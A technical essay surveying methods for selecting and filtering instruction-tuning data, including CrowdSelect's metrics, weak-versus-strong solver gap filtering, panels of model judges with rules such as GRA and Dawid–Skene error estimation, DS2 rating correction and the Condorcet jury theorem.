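$$Z_i = \frac{C_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad N_i = \frac{Z_i - \min(Z)}{\max(Z) - \min(Z)}, \qquad u_i = \text{quant}(N_i \mid N)$$

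Only the last step makes any difference. The other two shift and stretch the values without changing their order or relative spacing, and the quantile transformation gives the same output whether or not they come first. What remains is in effect the instruction's percentile in the pool. The final score is a weighted sum over the metrics M:

$$\hat{C}_i = \sum_{M} w_M \, u_i^{M}$$

With only three instructions, the percentiles are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under equal weights, B scores 2.0, A 1.5 and C 1.0. The paper's main setting gives difficulty and separability a weight of 1 and stability a weight of 2, so A and B tie at 2.5 and C stays at 1.0. Percentiles also discard how far apart the instructions' values are. B's separability is ten times A's, while A's is only slightly above C's, but both gaps count as 0.5.

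Li, Yang and colleagues tried nine sets of weights and chose this one based on the students' scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the same tests they used to compare CrowdSelect with other methods. It gave the best Arena-Hard score for three of the four students but the best MT-Bench score for only one. For the other three, the best MT-Bench score came from a setting with a negative weight on separability, which steers selection away from the high-separability instructions that the metric was designed to identify. So the experiments don't settle whether high separability is desirable.

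To keep the selection varied, CrowdSelect's last step clusters the instructions' embeddings into 10 groups and takes the same number of top-scoring instructions from each, so 1,000 pairs means 100 per group. Selection is therefore less strict in small groups. An instruction must score in the top 5% of a group of 2,000, but in the top 0.5% of a group of 20,000.

With so few groups, the rule spreads the selection over broad subjects but doesn't prevent near-duplicates. Two of the five instructions with the highest separability are about installing OpenCV, a computer-vision library, on Ubuntu 20.04. They would probably be in the same group, and both could easily be among its top 100. Han and Huang's similarity rule would be more likely to prevent such duplication.

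The four student models trained on the resulting pairs had 3 billion parameters each, and all scored higher than a random baseline on both tests.

### Hard instructions and broken ones

The paper lists the five instructions that rank highest on each metric. The five most difficult by this measure are an odd mix, and at least two of them have no correct answer in the requested form.

One instruction is to find x where x² + 3x − 2 = (x + 1)(x + 2). The right-hand side expands to x² + 3x + 2, so the equation reduces to −2 = 2 and has no solution. Another is to find the "minimum cost of x" when 1/(x + 3) = 3y and both x and y are positive integers. The left-hand side is at most 1/4 and the right-hand side is at least 3, so this equation has no solution either. The response printed with it nevertheless uses y = 1 and gives x = 2.

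A third instruction describes a singer "known for hits like" three songs and offers four names. The first song, "Swallowed in the Sea", is by Coldplay, whose singer isn't one of the four. The printed response chooses Thom Yorke. Of the remaining two instructions, one asks what percentage of wastewater sludge is hydrocarbons, which has no single answer, and the other asks which common typo can make innocent words look explicit.

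The paper calls these the top pairs by difficulty but also describes them as output from its fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear whether the student models trained on the printed responses. If they did, they learned to answer unanswerable questions confidently. If the students generated the responses themselves, their training hadn't taught them to recognize that the questions were unanswerable.

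These are the five most extreme cases out of 100,000, and the paper doesn't report how many of the selected 1,000 have similar faults. But selecting for a low mean score will probably pick out broken instructions, because the mean is low whenever no response scores well. This can happen because a problem is too hard for the models, because no good answer exists, or because the reward model gives low scores to anything that would count as an answer. The question about typos may be an example of the last case, since a helpful response has to include crude words, and a reward model that has learned to prefer harmless text might give all 19 responses low scores.

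There is also a more technical problem. The formula with which developers commonly train reward models depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Here r is the reward score, x is the instruction, and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. Adding the same amount f(x) to the score of every response to x doesn't change the difference between the scores, so the training loss stays the same. Training on these preferences therefore doesn't directly push the reward model to score responses about an equation and a travel plan on the same scale. Difficulty relies on a common scale because it ranks instructions by their mean scores. Separability and stability compare responses to the same instruction, so f(x) cancels out.

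Filtering for difficulty can turn a rare fault into a common one, especially when the filter keeps only the most extreme scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a pool of 100,000 instructions is broken, and that the lowest-scoring 1,000 include half of the broken instructions but only 0.5% of the sound ones. Those 1,000 would then contain about 500 broken instructions and 495 sound ones.

Combining metrics partly protects CrowdSelect from selecting broken instructions. If every response to a broken instruction is about equally bad, the scores will vary little and won't follow model size, as with C in the example. The five instructions with the highest combined score do look more sensible. They ask about the Dreamcast console's disc format, the full list of Oz books, ski resorts that are hard to reach, demolished buildings in New York, and how to install the speech-recognition software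 Kaldi on a "Rust-based" Debian machine. Most of them ask for obscure facts, and larger models tend to know more of those, which would explain the high separability and stability. The Kaldi request is still confused, because Rust is a programming language and Debian is not based on it.

A sound instruction can also be paired with a flawed response. Another example in the paper asks for five ways to generate electricity without a rotating generator. The response includes fuel cells but describes them as splitting water, the reverse of what they do. It also lists capacitors, which only store electricity.

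### Checking that an instruction can be answered

Looking at the best score as well as the mean would improve selection with little extra work. If one of 19 models solves a hard problem and scores 9 while the others score 2, the mean is about 2.4. An unanswerable question on which every model scores about 2.4 has the same mean, but its best score is only about 2.4, compared with 9 for the hard problem. This only works if the reward model can identify a correct solution, and it might also give a 9 to a confident but wrong answer.

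Checks that don't depend on a reward model are safer where they are possible. A computer algebra program would reject both of the faulty equations. For questions with short answers, a developer could compare the models' answers directly. Strong models that can solve a hard problem should get the same result, whereas guesses at the value of a nonexistent x are likely to differ. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, or correctly agree that there is no solution. In the latter case the instruction may be worth keeping, because a response that explains why the equation has no solution is useful training data.

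The natural way to check longer tasks is to try them out. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools), reports that a model asked to invent tasks from scratch tends to propose infeasible or unoriginal ones. Its pipeline therefore has the model draft tasks while browsing existing material, then build a working environment for each, with a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. *WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) examines why attempts fail, which an average score doesn't show. It uses trial runs to find tasks in which necessary information is missing or inconsistent, and repairs them while keeping the work they were meant to involve. In controlled comparisons, planning the information in advance and making these repairs reduced such defects and improved the trained models.

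### Selecting by the gap between a weak and a strong model

In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta writes new questions and keeps only those on which a stronger model succeeds and a weaker one fails. The same rule would also work as a filter on an existing pool of questions.

The first experiment makes questions from computer science papers. One model, Kimi-K2.6, reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for marking. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion, both from the Qwen3.5 family, each answer the question up to three times, and Kimi-K2.6 marks the answers against the rubric. If w is the weak solver's average mark and s the strong solver's, the system accepts the question only when

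$$s \ge 0.65, \qquad w < 0.5, \qquad s - w \ge 0.2$$

Otherwise, the system reports what went wrong, and Kimi-K2.6 writes a different question about the same paper. The condition on the gap is needed because marks of 0.66 and 0.49 would meet the other two conditions even though they are close together.

The rule would treat instructions A, B and C quite differently from any of CrowdSelect's metrics. If the solvers are the smallest and largest models of the first family, and their scores are divided by 10, B passes because the weak solver gets 0.2 and the strong solver gets 0.8. A fails because the weak solver gets 0.6. C, which came first under the difficulty metric, fails because the strong solver gets only 0.3.

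Without the loop, the questions barely distinguished the two solvers, which averaged 0.677 and 0.696. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average and widened the gap, with the solvers averaging 0.458 and 0.772. Of the failed rounds, 80% produced a question that was too easy, and 13% produced one that the strong solver couldn't reliably answer either. Questions in the second group would score well on a measure like difficulty, but Autodata discards them, including any that were sound but too hard for the strong solver.

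Questions that passed the gap test went through a final check, which removed those that relied on references to the source paper, gave too little context or had a badly formed rubric. Only 1,300 of about 2,800 accepted questions remained. When Kulikov and colleagues later had a model improve the system's prompts, it found some failures in the marking, where a faulty rubric can make an easy question look impossible. Rubrics that deducted points for errors had often done so wrongly, which lowered the strong solver's mark, and some weights were in a format that the software couldn't read.

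A wider gap is not always better. In a second experiment, with questions about legal documents, the first drafts had a very wide gap, as the weak solver averaged 0.159 and the strong one 0.717. The fixed thresholds would have accepted most of them. But the weak solver was also the student, and it was going to learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training favours the better ones. The method used here, GRPO, gives attempt i an advantage that depends on its reward r_i relative to the rest of the group:

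$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If every attempt scores zero, none is better than the others and the student learns nothing from the question. On many of the legal questions, at least four of the weak solver's five attempts scored zero. Kulikov and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a judge that also considered how much the attempts varied. The gap on accepted questions then narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415, while the typical spread of the weak solver's marks on a question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points.

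This reason for avoiding very hard questions doesn't apply directly to instruction tuning. A student model that copies a reference response can learn from a question it always gets wrong, as long as the response is right. Requiring a strong model to succeed matters more in instruction tuning, because the student will also copy a failed attempt.

The selected questions made better training material. On a held-out set of the harder computer science questions, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 0.366 before training, 0.500 after training on questions written without the loop, and 0.632 after training on the same number of questions from the loop. On the easier questions, the student trained on the loop's questions scored 0.774, against 0.727 for the one trained on the others. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the rubrics, gave the training rewards and marked these tests, which could exaggerate the difference.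 But for law, Kulikov and colleagues used an existing benchmark and also had GPT-5 mark the answers, and the student trained on the loop's questions still led by 0.441 to 0.377. The benefit was much smaller on a benchmark of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where training on the loop's questions raised accuracy by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for questions written without it.

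### Starting from an agent's failures

In October, Esakkiraja's *AutoSynthData* (2026) introduced a method that the business-software company ServiceNow uses to apply a similar idea to agents. According to an AI-written summary, SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), the method combines the failures of the agent being trained with a stronger teacher's successful runs. It uses both to generate new tasks for the same software environment, each with a program that verifies the result.

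The agent's failures serve the same purpose as low scores in CrowdSelect, but they come from the model being trained. This matters because nineteen other models may all struggle with a task the agent can already do, or all succeed at one it can't. Selecting tasks by failure alone would have the same weakness as selecting them by difficulty, since an agent also fails when a task is impossible, for example because it refers to a customer record that doesn't exist. The teacher's successful run is evidence that a task of this sort can be done, and the verifier checks the result without relying on another model's opinion.

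Errors that the stronger models share can still affect questions without such a verifier. Suppose a model writes a rubric that gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and the strong solver gives the same answer, while the weak solver correctly answers "Dodoma". The strong solver gets full marks and the weak one gets none, so the question passes Autodata's thresholds with the widest possible gap. Training on it would teach the student to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

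## How does a panel of models decide what to keep, and how can its mistakes be corrected?

CrowdSelect uses 19 models to write responses but a single reward model to score them, and Autodata relies on Kimi-K2.6 for most of its scoring. If that scorer misjudges an example, later steps are unlikely to correct the error. A panel divides the scoring among several models. Their verdicts will sometimes conflict, so the developer needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Different rules can select quite different pairs from the same scores.

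### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose that each of three judges passes 90% of sound pairs and 30% of faulty ones, that they make their errors independently, and that half the pool is faulty. These numbers are invented, but they show what each rule does:

| Rule | Sound pairs kept | Faulty pairs kept | Faulty share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 90.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
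| Any judge approves | 99.9% | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| A majority approves | 97.2% | 21.6% | 18.2% |
| All three approve | 72.9% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Requiring a unanimous vote discards more than a quarter of the sound pairs. This loss matters little when the pool is many times larger than the training set, so a strict rule suits data selection better than most other uses of judges. However, the discarded pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. Weak judges probably object more often to unusual or difficult pairs, so a unanimous panel may leave a blander dataset.

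Real panels catch far fewer faults than this example implies, partly because judges tend to approve too much and make many of the same errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 models as validators. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Rejecting any output that drew at least four objections caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Requiring ten approvals is nearly the same rule, but it did slightly worse because a missing verdict counted as an objection. Models sometimes fail to return a usable verdict, so developers have to decide how to count missing ones.

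Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They used three fairly small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) to check answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and decided each correct-or-incorrect verdict by majority vote. For ratings from 1 to 5 they averaged the scores, because three judges often produced no clear majority. They measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On three sets of questions the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4, and it cost about an eighth to a seventh as much.

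The comparison with GPT-4 makes the panel look a little better than it is, because telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also beat its best member by at most 0.014, and on the third set Haiku alone did slightly better. The panel offered consistency, since the best single judge changed from one set to another and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

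Panels of three are still common. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining three different judges, with varied prompts and scales, cut average bias by about 35% to 37% on two rating tasks, and that adding more judges helped only slightly. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models' disagreement was systematic, and Gemini was the strictest.

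A strict judge that marks every pair one point lower reduces all the average scores equally, so the ranking stays the same but fewer pairs reach a fixed threshold. If different judges score different pairs, differences in strictness change the ranking too. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores would remove this bias.

### GRA: reviewers and an adjudicator

Gao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LMs Matches Large LMs*, use a panel while producing the data. Their method, GRA, takes its name from its three roles: generator, reviewer and adjudicator. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fill these roles, and the assignment changes at random. (One of them, Tulu 3, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, which is also on the panel, so the five are less varied than they look.)

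The generator combines keywords and summaries from existing examples into a new instruction and writes a response. Reviewers drawn from the other models first check the instruction. If any reviewer finds it unreasonable, incomplete or unclear, GRA rejects it at once. Otherwise, the reviewers score the response in whole numbers from 0 to 10 for correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance, coherence and ethicality. Each reviewer's final score is the average of the six.

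Let μ be the mean of the reviewers' scores and σ their standard deviation. GRA decides as follows:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \mu < 8 \\ \text{accept} & \text{if } \mu \ge 8 \text{ and } \sigma \le 1.5 \\ \text{send to adjudicator} & \text{if } \mu \ge 8 \text{ and } \sigma > 1.5 \end{cases}$$

The adjudicator is a model that neither wrote nor reviewed the pair. It reads the reviewers' comments and scores the response again on the same criteria, and GRA keeps the pair only if the new score is at least 8. Consensus here means agreement on scores, since GRA doesn't compare how the models themselves would answer the instruction. Finally, GRA goes through the accepted pairs from the highest score down and drops any whose embedding is too similar to that of a pair already in the data.

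Gao and colleagues give an example. The task is to add up every whole number up to 100 that both 3 and 5 divide exactly. These are the multiples of 15, so the answer is

$$15 + 30 + 45 + 60 + 75 + 90 = 315$$

The response says 90, which is only the last term. One reviewer nevertheless found no misstatement and gave an average of 9.83. Another praised the "clear and correct explanation" and gave 9.67. The third noticed that the calculation was wrong and gave 4.5. The mean and standard deviation are

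$$\mu = \frac{9.83 + 9.67 + 4.50}{3} = 8.0, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1.83^2 + 1.67^2 + (-3.50)^2}{3}} = 2.48$$

The mean just reaches the threshold, but the deviation is too high, so the pair goes to the adjudicator. The paper gives the adjudicator's score as 4.5, and GRA discards the pair. (The paper lists seven individual scores for the adjudicator instead of six. They average 3.86, which would also fail.) Other rules would have treated the same reviews differently:

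| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 8 | 8.0 | Keep |
| Most reviewers give at least 8 | 2 of 3 | Keep |
| Every reviewer gives at least 8 | One gives 4.5 | Discard |
| GRA | High deviation, then 4.5 from the adjudicator | Discard |

Simple averaging would have put the wrong sum into the training data. But if any reviewer had taken off one more point on any criterion, the mean would have fallen to 7.94 and GRA would have rejected the pair without an adjudicator.

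Pairs that reach the adjudicator have typically come close to rejection, as this one did. Suppose two reviewers both give 10. If the third gives less than 4, the mean falls below 8 and GRA rejects the pair. If the third gives 7 or more, the standard deviation is small enough for GRA to accept it. Only scores from 4 to about 6.8 lead to adjudication. If the two reviewers both give 9, the pair never reaches the adjudicator, because any third score low enough to raise the standard deviation above 1.5 also lowers the mean below 8. GRA therefore accepts a pair with scores of 9, 9 and 6 despite the third reviewer's lower score.

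Averaging the six criteria causes a more serious problem. A response that scores 0 for correctness and 10 for everything else averages 8.33. If all three reviewers spotted the error and scored the response this way, the deviation would be zero and GRA would accept it. In practice, one impression seems to affect all of a reviewer's scores, which partly prevents this. In the published example, the reviewer that found the arithmetic error gave correctness a 6 and ethicality a 3, assuming the scores follow the paper's order of criteria. Setting a separate minimum score for correctness would be safer than relying on this effect.

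Reading the reviewers' comments could help the adjudicator, because a specific objection, such as a miscalculated series, is easy to check once somebody has pointed it out. But two confident endorsements might sway a weak adjudicator, and one published example can't show which happens more often. If the third reviewer in that example had also missed the mistake, the scores would have agreed and the adjudicator would never have seen the pair. Replacing the adjudicator with a majority vote lowered the trained student's average test score by less than a point.

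### Estimating how often each judge is wrong

GRA gives every reviewer equal weight. But if one reviewer usually catches arithmetic errors and the others rarely do, its objection should count for more than their approval. Developers could measure how reliable each reviewer is by testing it on examples that people have checked, but they may not have any.

A method for estimating such error rates without the right answers is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers to the same question. The method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true category. Three invented judges might have these:

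| Judge | Passes a sound pair | Fails a sound pair | Passes a faulty pair | Fails a faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The numbers come from an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, who used the method on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words. Let π_k be the share of items in category k, and θ_{j,k,y} the probability that judge j gives the label y to an item of category k. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item's true category z is k, given the labels y_j, is

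$$P(z = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

Suppose that only 20% of the pool is sound, that A and B pass a pair, and that C fails it. The two products are

$$\text{sound: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975, \qquad \text{faulty: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

The probability that the pair is sound is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, although two of the three judges passed it. It is low partly because most of the pool is faulty. If half the pool were sound, the probability would still be only 0.34, because C fails just one sound pair in ten and approval from A and B is weak evidence.

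This calculation needs the confusion matrices, and estimating them seems to require the true categories. Dawid and Skene solve this problem by estimating each in turn. A developer can start by treating the majority verdict on each pair as true and counting how often each judge passes pairs in each category. These counts give a first set of matrices, and the formula converts the matrices into new probabilities for every pair. The new probabilities give better counts, and the process repeats until the estimates barely change. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model this way to the yes-or-no verdicts of language models, adding a small constant to stabilise the estimates.

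The method handles some bad judges well. A judge that passes 90% of sound pairs and 90% of faulty ones has no effect on the result, because its verdicts are equally likely for either kind. A very strict judge can still be useful, because its rare approvals are strong evidence. Even a judge that is always wrong would be informative if the other judges' verdicts showed that it was. But swapping the sound and faulty categories fits the verdicts equally well, so the method needs a rule for deciding which is which. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses agreement with the majority, so the method can't separate sound pairs from faulty ones if most of the judges are wrong more often than right.

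The formula multiplies the judges' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true category is known. Two models trained on similar text will often make the same mistake. The method then counts their agreement as evidence of reliability, gives both too much weight and produces overconfident estimates. Reweighting cannot correct the verdict on a pair that every judge gets wrong, as happened with 51 items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

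There are two main responses to this problem. *CARE* (2026) adds the shared causes of error to the statistical model and still uses no labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) assumes that the developer can get a few human labels, and favours using them to calibrate all the judges over picking a smaller panel.

### One rater and three similar examples

Dawid and Skene's approach needs several ratings of the same pair. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced DS2, which needs only one rating per pair. DS2 compares one model's ratings of three similar pairs instead of three raters' labels for one pair.

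The rater scores each pair from 1 to 10 according to its rarity, complexity and informativeness. DS2 merges the lowest four scores and the highest two, which leaves a scale from 0 to 5. It then estimates a score transition matrix T, which is a confusion matrix for ratings:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{rated } j \mid \text{true score } i)$$

DS2 has no human ratings, so it assumes that a pair and its two nearest neighbours in embedding space deserve the same score. Under that assumption, any difference between their ratings is an error by the rater.

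The calculation is easiest to follow with only two scores, "sound" and "faulty". Let p be the share of pairs that are truly sound, a the probability that the rater calls a sound pair sound, and b the probability that it calls a faulty pair sound. If errors on neighbouring pairs are independent, the chances that one pair, two neighbours or all three neighbours get the rating "sound" are

$$m_1 = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad m_2 = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2, \qquad m_3 = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3$$

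The developer can count all three in the data. Suppose they are 0.54, 0.378 and 0.3078. To solve for a and b, treat them as the two roots of the equation t² = st − r. Then

$$m_2 = s\,m_1 - r, \qquad m_3 = s\,m_2 - r\,m_1$$

which gives s = 1.2 and r = 0.27. The roots are 0.9 and 0.3, and p comes out as 0.4. So the rater recognises 90% of sound pairs but also approves 30% of faulty ones, and 40% of the pool is sound. A single neighbour would supply only two equations for three unknowns, which is why DS2 uses two. With six possible scores the principle is the same, but the equations are more complicated and a program solves them numerically.

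The matrix describes the rater's errors in general without identifying the misrated pairs. DS2 first uses Bayes' rule to estimate how many there are. Of the N_i pairs with rating i, the expected number of errors is

$$\tilde{N}_i \approx N_i \left(1 - \frac{P(\text{rated } i \mid \text{true } i)\, P(\text{true } i)}{P(\text{rated } i)}\right)$$

In a pool of 10,000 pairs, the example has 5,400 rated sound, and the formula gives 5,400 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.54) = 1,800 errors among them. DS2 would flag the 1,800 pairs whose ratings agree least with their neighbours' ratings, as candidates for replacement with a score based on those neighbours.

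DS2's correction tends to pull unusual ratings towards the most common one. The Llama and Mistral raters gave a 3 to a large share of the pool, so a pair rated 5 often has neighbours rated 3, and correction lowers its rating whether or not it deserved the 5. Pang and colleagues limit the effect by correcting only when a measure of confidence is high enough, but the number of high ratings still fell and the number of 3s rose. For the final selection, DS2 takes the pairs with the highest corrected scores first. Among pairs with equal scores, it prefers those farthest from their neighbours, which adds variety.

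### What correction added

Pang and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 drawn from five instruction datasets. They repeated the selection with three raters (GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and three students. These are the students' averages over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and multilingual question answering, with the range across raters:

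| Student | Random 10,000 | All 300,000 | DS2 without correction | DS2 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4 | 57.7 | 59.2 to 60.7 | 60.2 to 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 to 51.5 | 51.1 to 52.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.8 | 38.0 | 35.5 to 37.7 | 36.6 to 38.0 |

Correction raised the average in eight of the nine combinations of rater and student, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and left it unchanged in the ninth. This consistency suggests a real but small effect. Individual gains can depend on very few questions. With Llama-3.1 as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the rater, correction added 1.2 points to the average, of which 1.1 came from 11 more correct answers on a 200-question mathematics test. Whichever model did the rating, DS2 beat training on the full pool for the two newer students but not for Llama-2.

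The ranking was different when GPT-4o-mini compared each student's answers with those of a student trained on the full pool. When GPT-4o-mini had also rated the training data, the Llama-3.1 student had a win rate of 74.4% with AlpaGasus's simpler filter and 71.9% with DS2, counting ties as half a win. The Mistral student's win rates were 81.7% and 72.5%. Using the same model to rate the data and judge the results may favour data selected by that model's uncorrected scores.

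Pang and colleagues also tried a crude panel. They pooled every example that any of the three raters had given a 5, about 8,000, and filled the remaining places with examples that all three had rated 4. The Llama-3.1 student trained on this set averaged 58.2, below DS2 with any single rater. The Mistral student averaged 48.9, slightly worse than with random data. One would expect weak results when a single 5 is enough to include an example, because every rater's mistaken 5s enter the set.

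### When similar examples deserve different scores

DS2's assumption fails when a small change in wording greatly changes the quality of an answer. Suppose the pool contains the question about Tanzania three times, twice with the answer "Dar es Salaam" and once with "Dodoma". The three pairs have almost the same embedding, so DS2 treats them as equally good. If the rater correctly scores the two wrong answers 1 and the right one 4, the 4 is the outlier, and DS2 may lower it.

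Pang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but reply that their ratings cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness, and that averaging over the whole pool makes the matrix robust to some violations. In fact the rating prompt lists only rarity, complexity and informativeness, so correctness affects a rating only if the rater considers it unprompted. This omission makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes a high corrected score weak evidence that an answer is true.

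Some of the paper's examples fit the assumption poorly. One group of neighbours contains the answer "Rusty Red" to a question about the colour of Mars, a full sentence answering the same question, and a request to write a quiz question whose answer is Mars. GPT-4o-mini rated them 2, 5 and 1. It's at least as likely that the three pairs differ in value as that the ratings are noisy.

As further evidence, Pang and colleagues measured the average gap between each pair's rating and those of its two neighbours. Before correction, the gap was at most one point for 81.0% of pairs when GPT-4o-mini was the rater, but only 58.3% when Llama was. Correction raised Llama's figure to 78.8%, but this doesn't support the assumption, because correction moves ratings towards those of their neighbours and would narrow the gaps even if the neighbours deserved different scores.

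DS2 also needs the rater's errors on neighbouring pairs to be independent. If the rater makes the same mistake on all three pairs, the ratings agree perfectly and the estimated matrix makes the rater look reliable. DS2 does not correct such consistent errors, and neither do repeated readings from one model. Using a single matrix for the whole pool is also a problem, because a rater may be much less accurate on mathematics than on casual conversation.

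### Rewriting low-rated pairs

A low-scoring pair can still contain useful material. The question may be good and the answer poor, or two incomplete examples may each contain something the other lacks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, tried to recover this material. They took about 300,000 pairs from the same five datasets, rated them with GPT-4o-mini and corrected the ratings with DS2's procedure. They used the pairs with scores of 0 to 2 as their source, excluding code, tables and other examples that depend on exact formatting, which left 123,786 pairs.

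The method groups similar pairs, picks representatives and has GPT-4o-mini combine them into new pairs. The model first identifies how the sources relate, and the program then selects three of nine strategies for merging them. The model checks whether each new pair keeps the key terms and has a clear question, enough context and a direct answer. Each kind of failure triggers a prewritten repair instruction, and the model tries again, up to three attempts in all. A second round of checks and repairs changes only the response. The method produced 54,888 new pairs.

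A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on these pairs averaged 57.4 across five tests and two training runs. It averaged 51.8 when trained on the original low-rated pairs, 56.0 on the 131,247 high-rated pairs and 56.8 on the full pool. The corresponding averages for a Mistral-7B student were 52.2, 45.7, 50.3 and 48.7. Llama's gain over the full pool is negligible, since it is smaller than the difference between the two full-pool runs. The gain over the original low-rated pairs is much larger, and it depended on the checks and repairs. Merging the same representatives in a single step gave only 51.9 for Llama and 45.6 for Mistral.

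The new pairs still contained many faults. In a manual check of 30 pairs, 28 had clear questions, but only 18 had faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 passed every criterion. The sample is small, so the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the pairs, so it probably missed some of its own errors. GRA at least keeps the generator off the review panel. Yang and colleagues note that a change in the mix of subjects may also explain part of the training gains. For Llama, about two-thirds of the improvement over the low-rated pairs came from one multilingual question-answering test.

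### Learning which answer to trust

If some questions have known answers, a developer can train a program to predict which of a panel's answers are correct. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, did this with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answers a question, and the program turns each answer into numerical features, including its similarity to the other answers, the size of the group of similar answers it belongs to, its length, the model's stated confidence, the model's past accuracy on the subject, and a score for the quality of the reasoning. The program learns from about 3,200 questions to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and picks the answer with the highest probability. It doesn't select training data, but a developer could use its output for that.

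On 800 other questions in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, the best version was right 60.3% of the time. Choosing the best single model for each subject gave 55.6%, and a majority vote gave only 52.2% because two weaker models could outvote a better one. Measures of similarity between answers mattered most, but it also helped to consider which models agreed. In a simpler version of the program, removing the similarity measures lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.0%, and removing confidence and the information about each model lowered it to 55.3%.

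Some details in the paper are inconsistent. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, but according to Pang and colleagues the test has only 818. Two of the case studies describe a correct minority of two models, which is impossible on a panel of three. The results therefore need repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

To select data this way, a developer would keep a response only if the program gave it a high enough probability of being correct. Only about 78% of the answers that the program rated 80% to 90% likely to be correct actually were, so more than a fifth of the responses in a dataset built from that group would be wrong. The program also needs retraining when the models on the panel change, and it may be less accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. Open-ended requests, such as those for stories or advice, have no single correct answer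 to train it on.

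## When do several models judge better than one?

A panel can correct one judge's mistake only if enough of the other judges avoid it. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers majority votes between two options, such as keeping or discarding a pair. If each judge is right more often than not, and the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake about a pair doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that the original theorem also assumes equally accurate judges.

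If each of N judges is right with probability p, and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). With nine such judges, the figure rises to 90.1%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 26.7% of the time, so adding judges makes the vote less accurate.

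### Effective votes

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When every judge's error has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation r, the average of N judges has the variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)r\right]$$

An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

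$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

Nine judges whose votes have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/r = 2.

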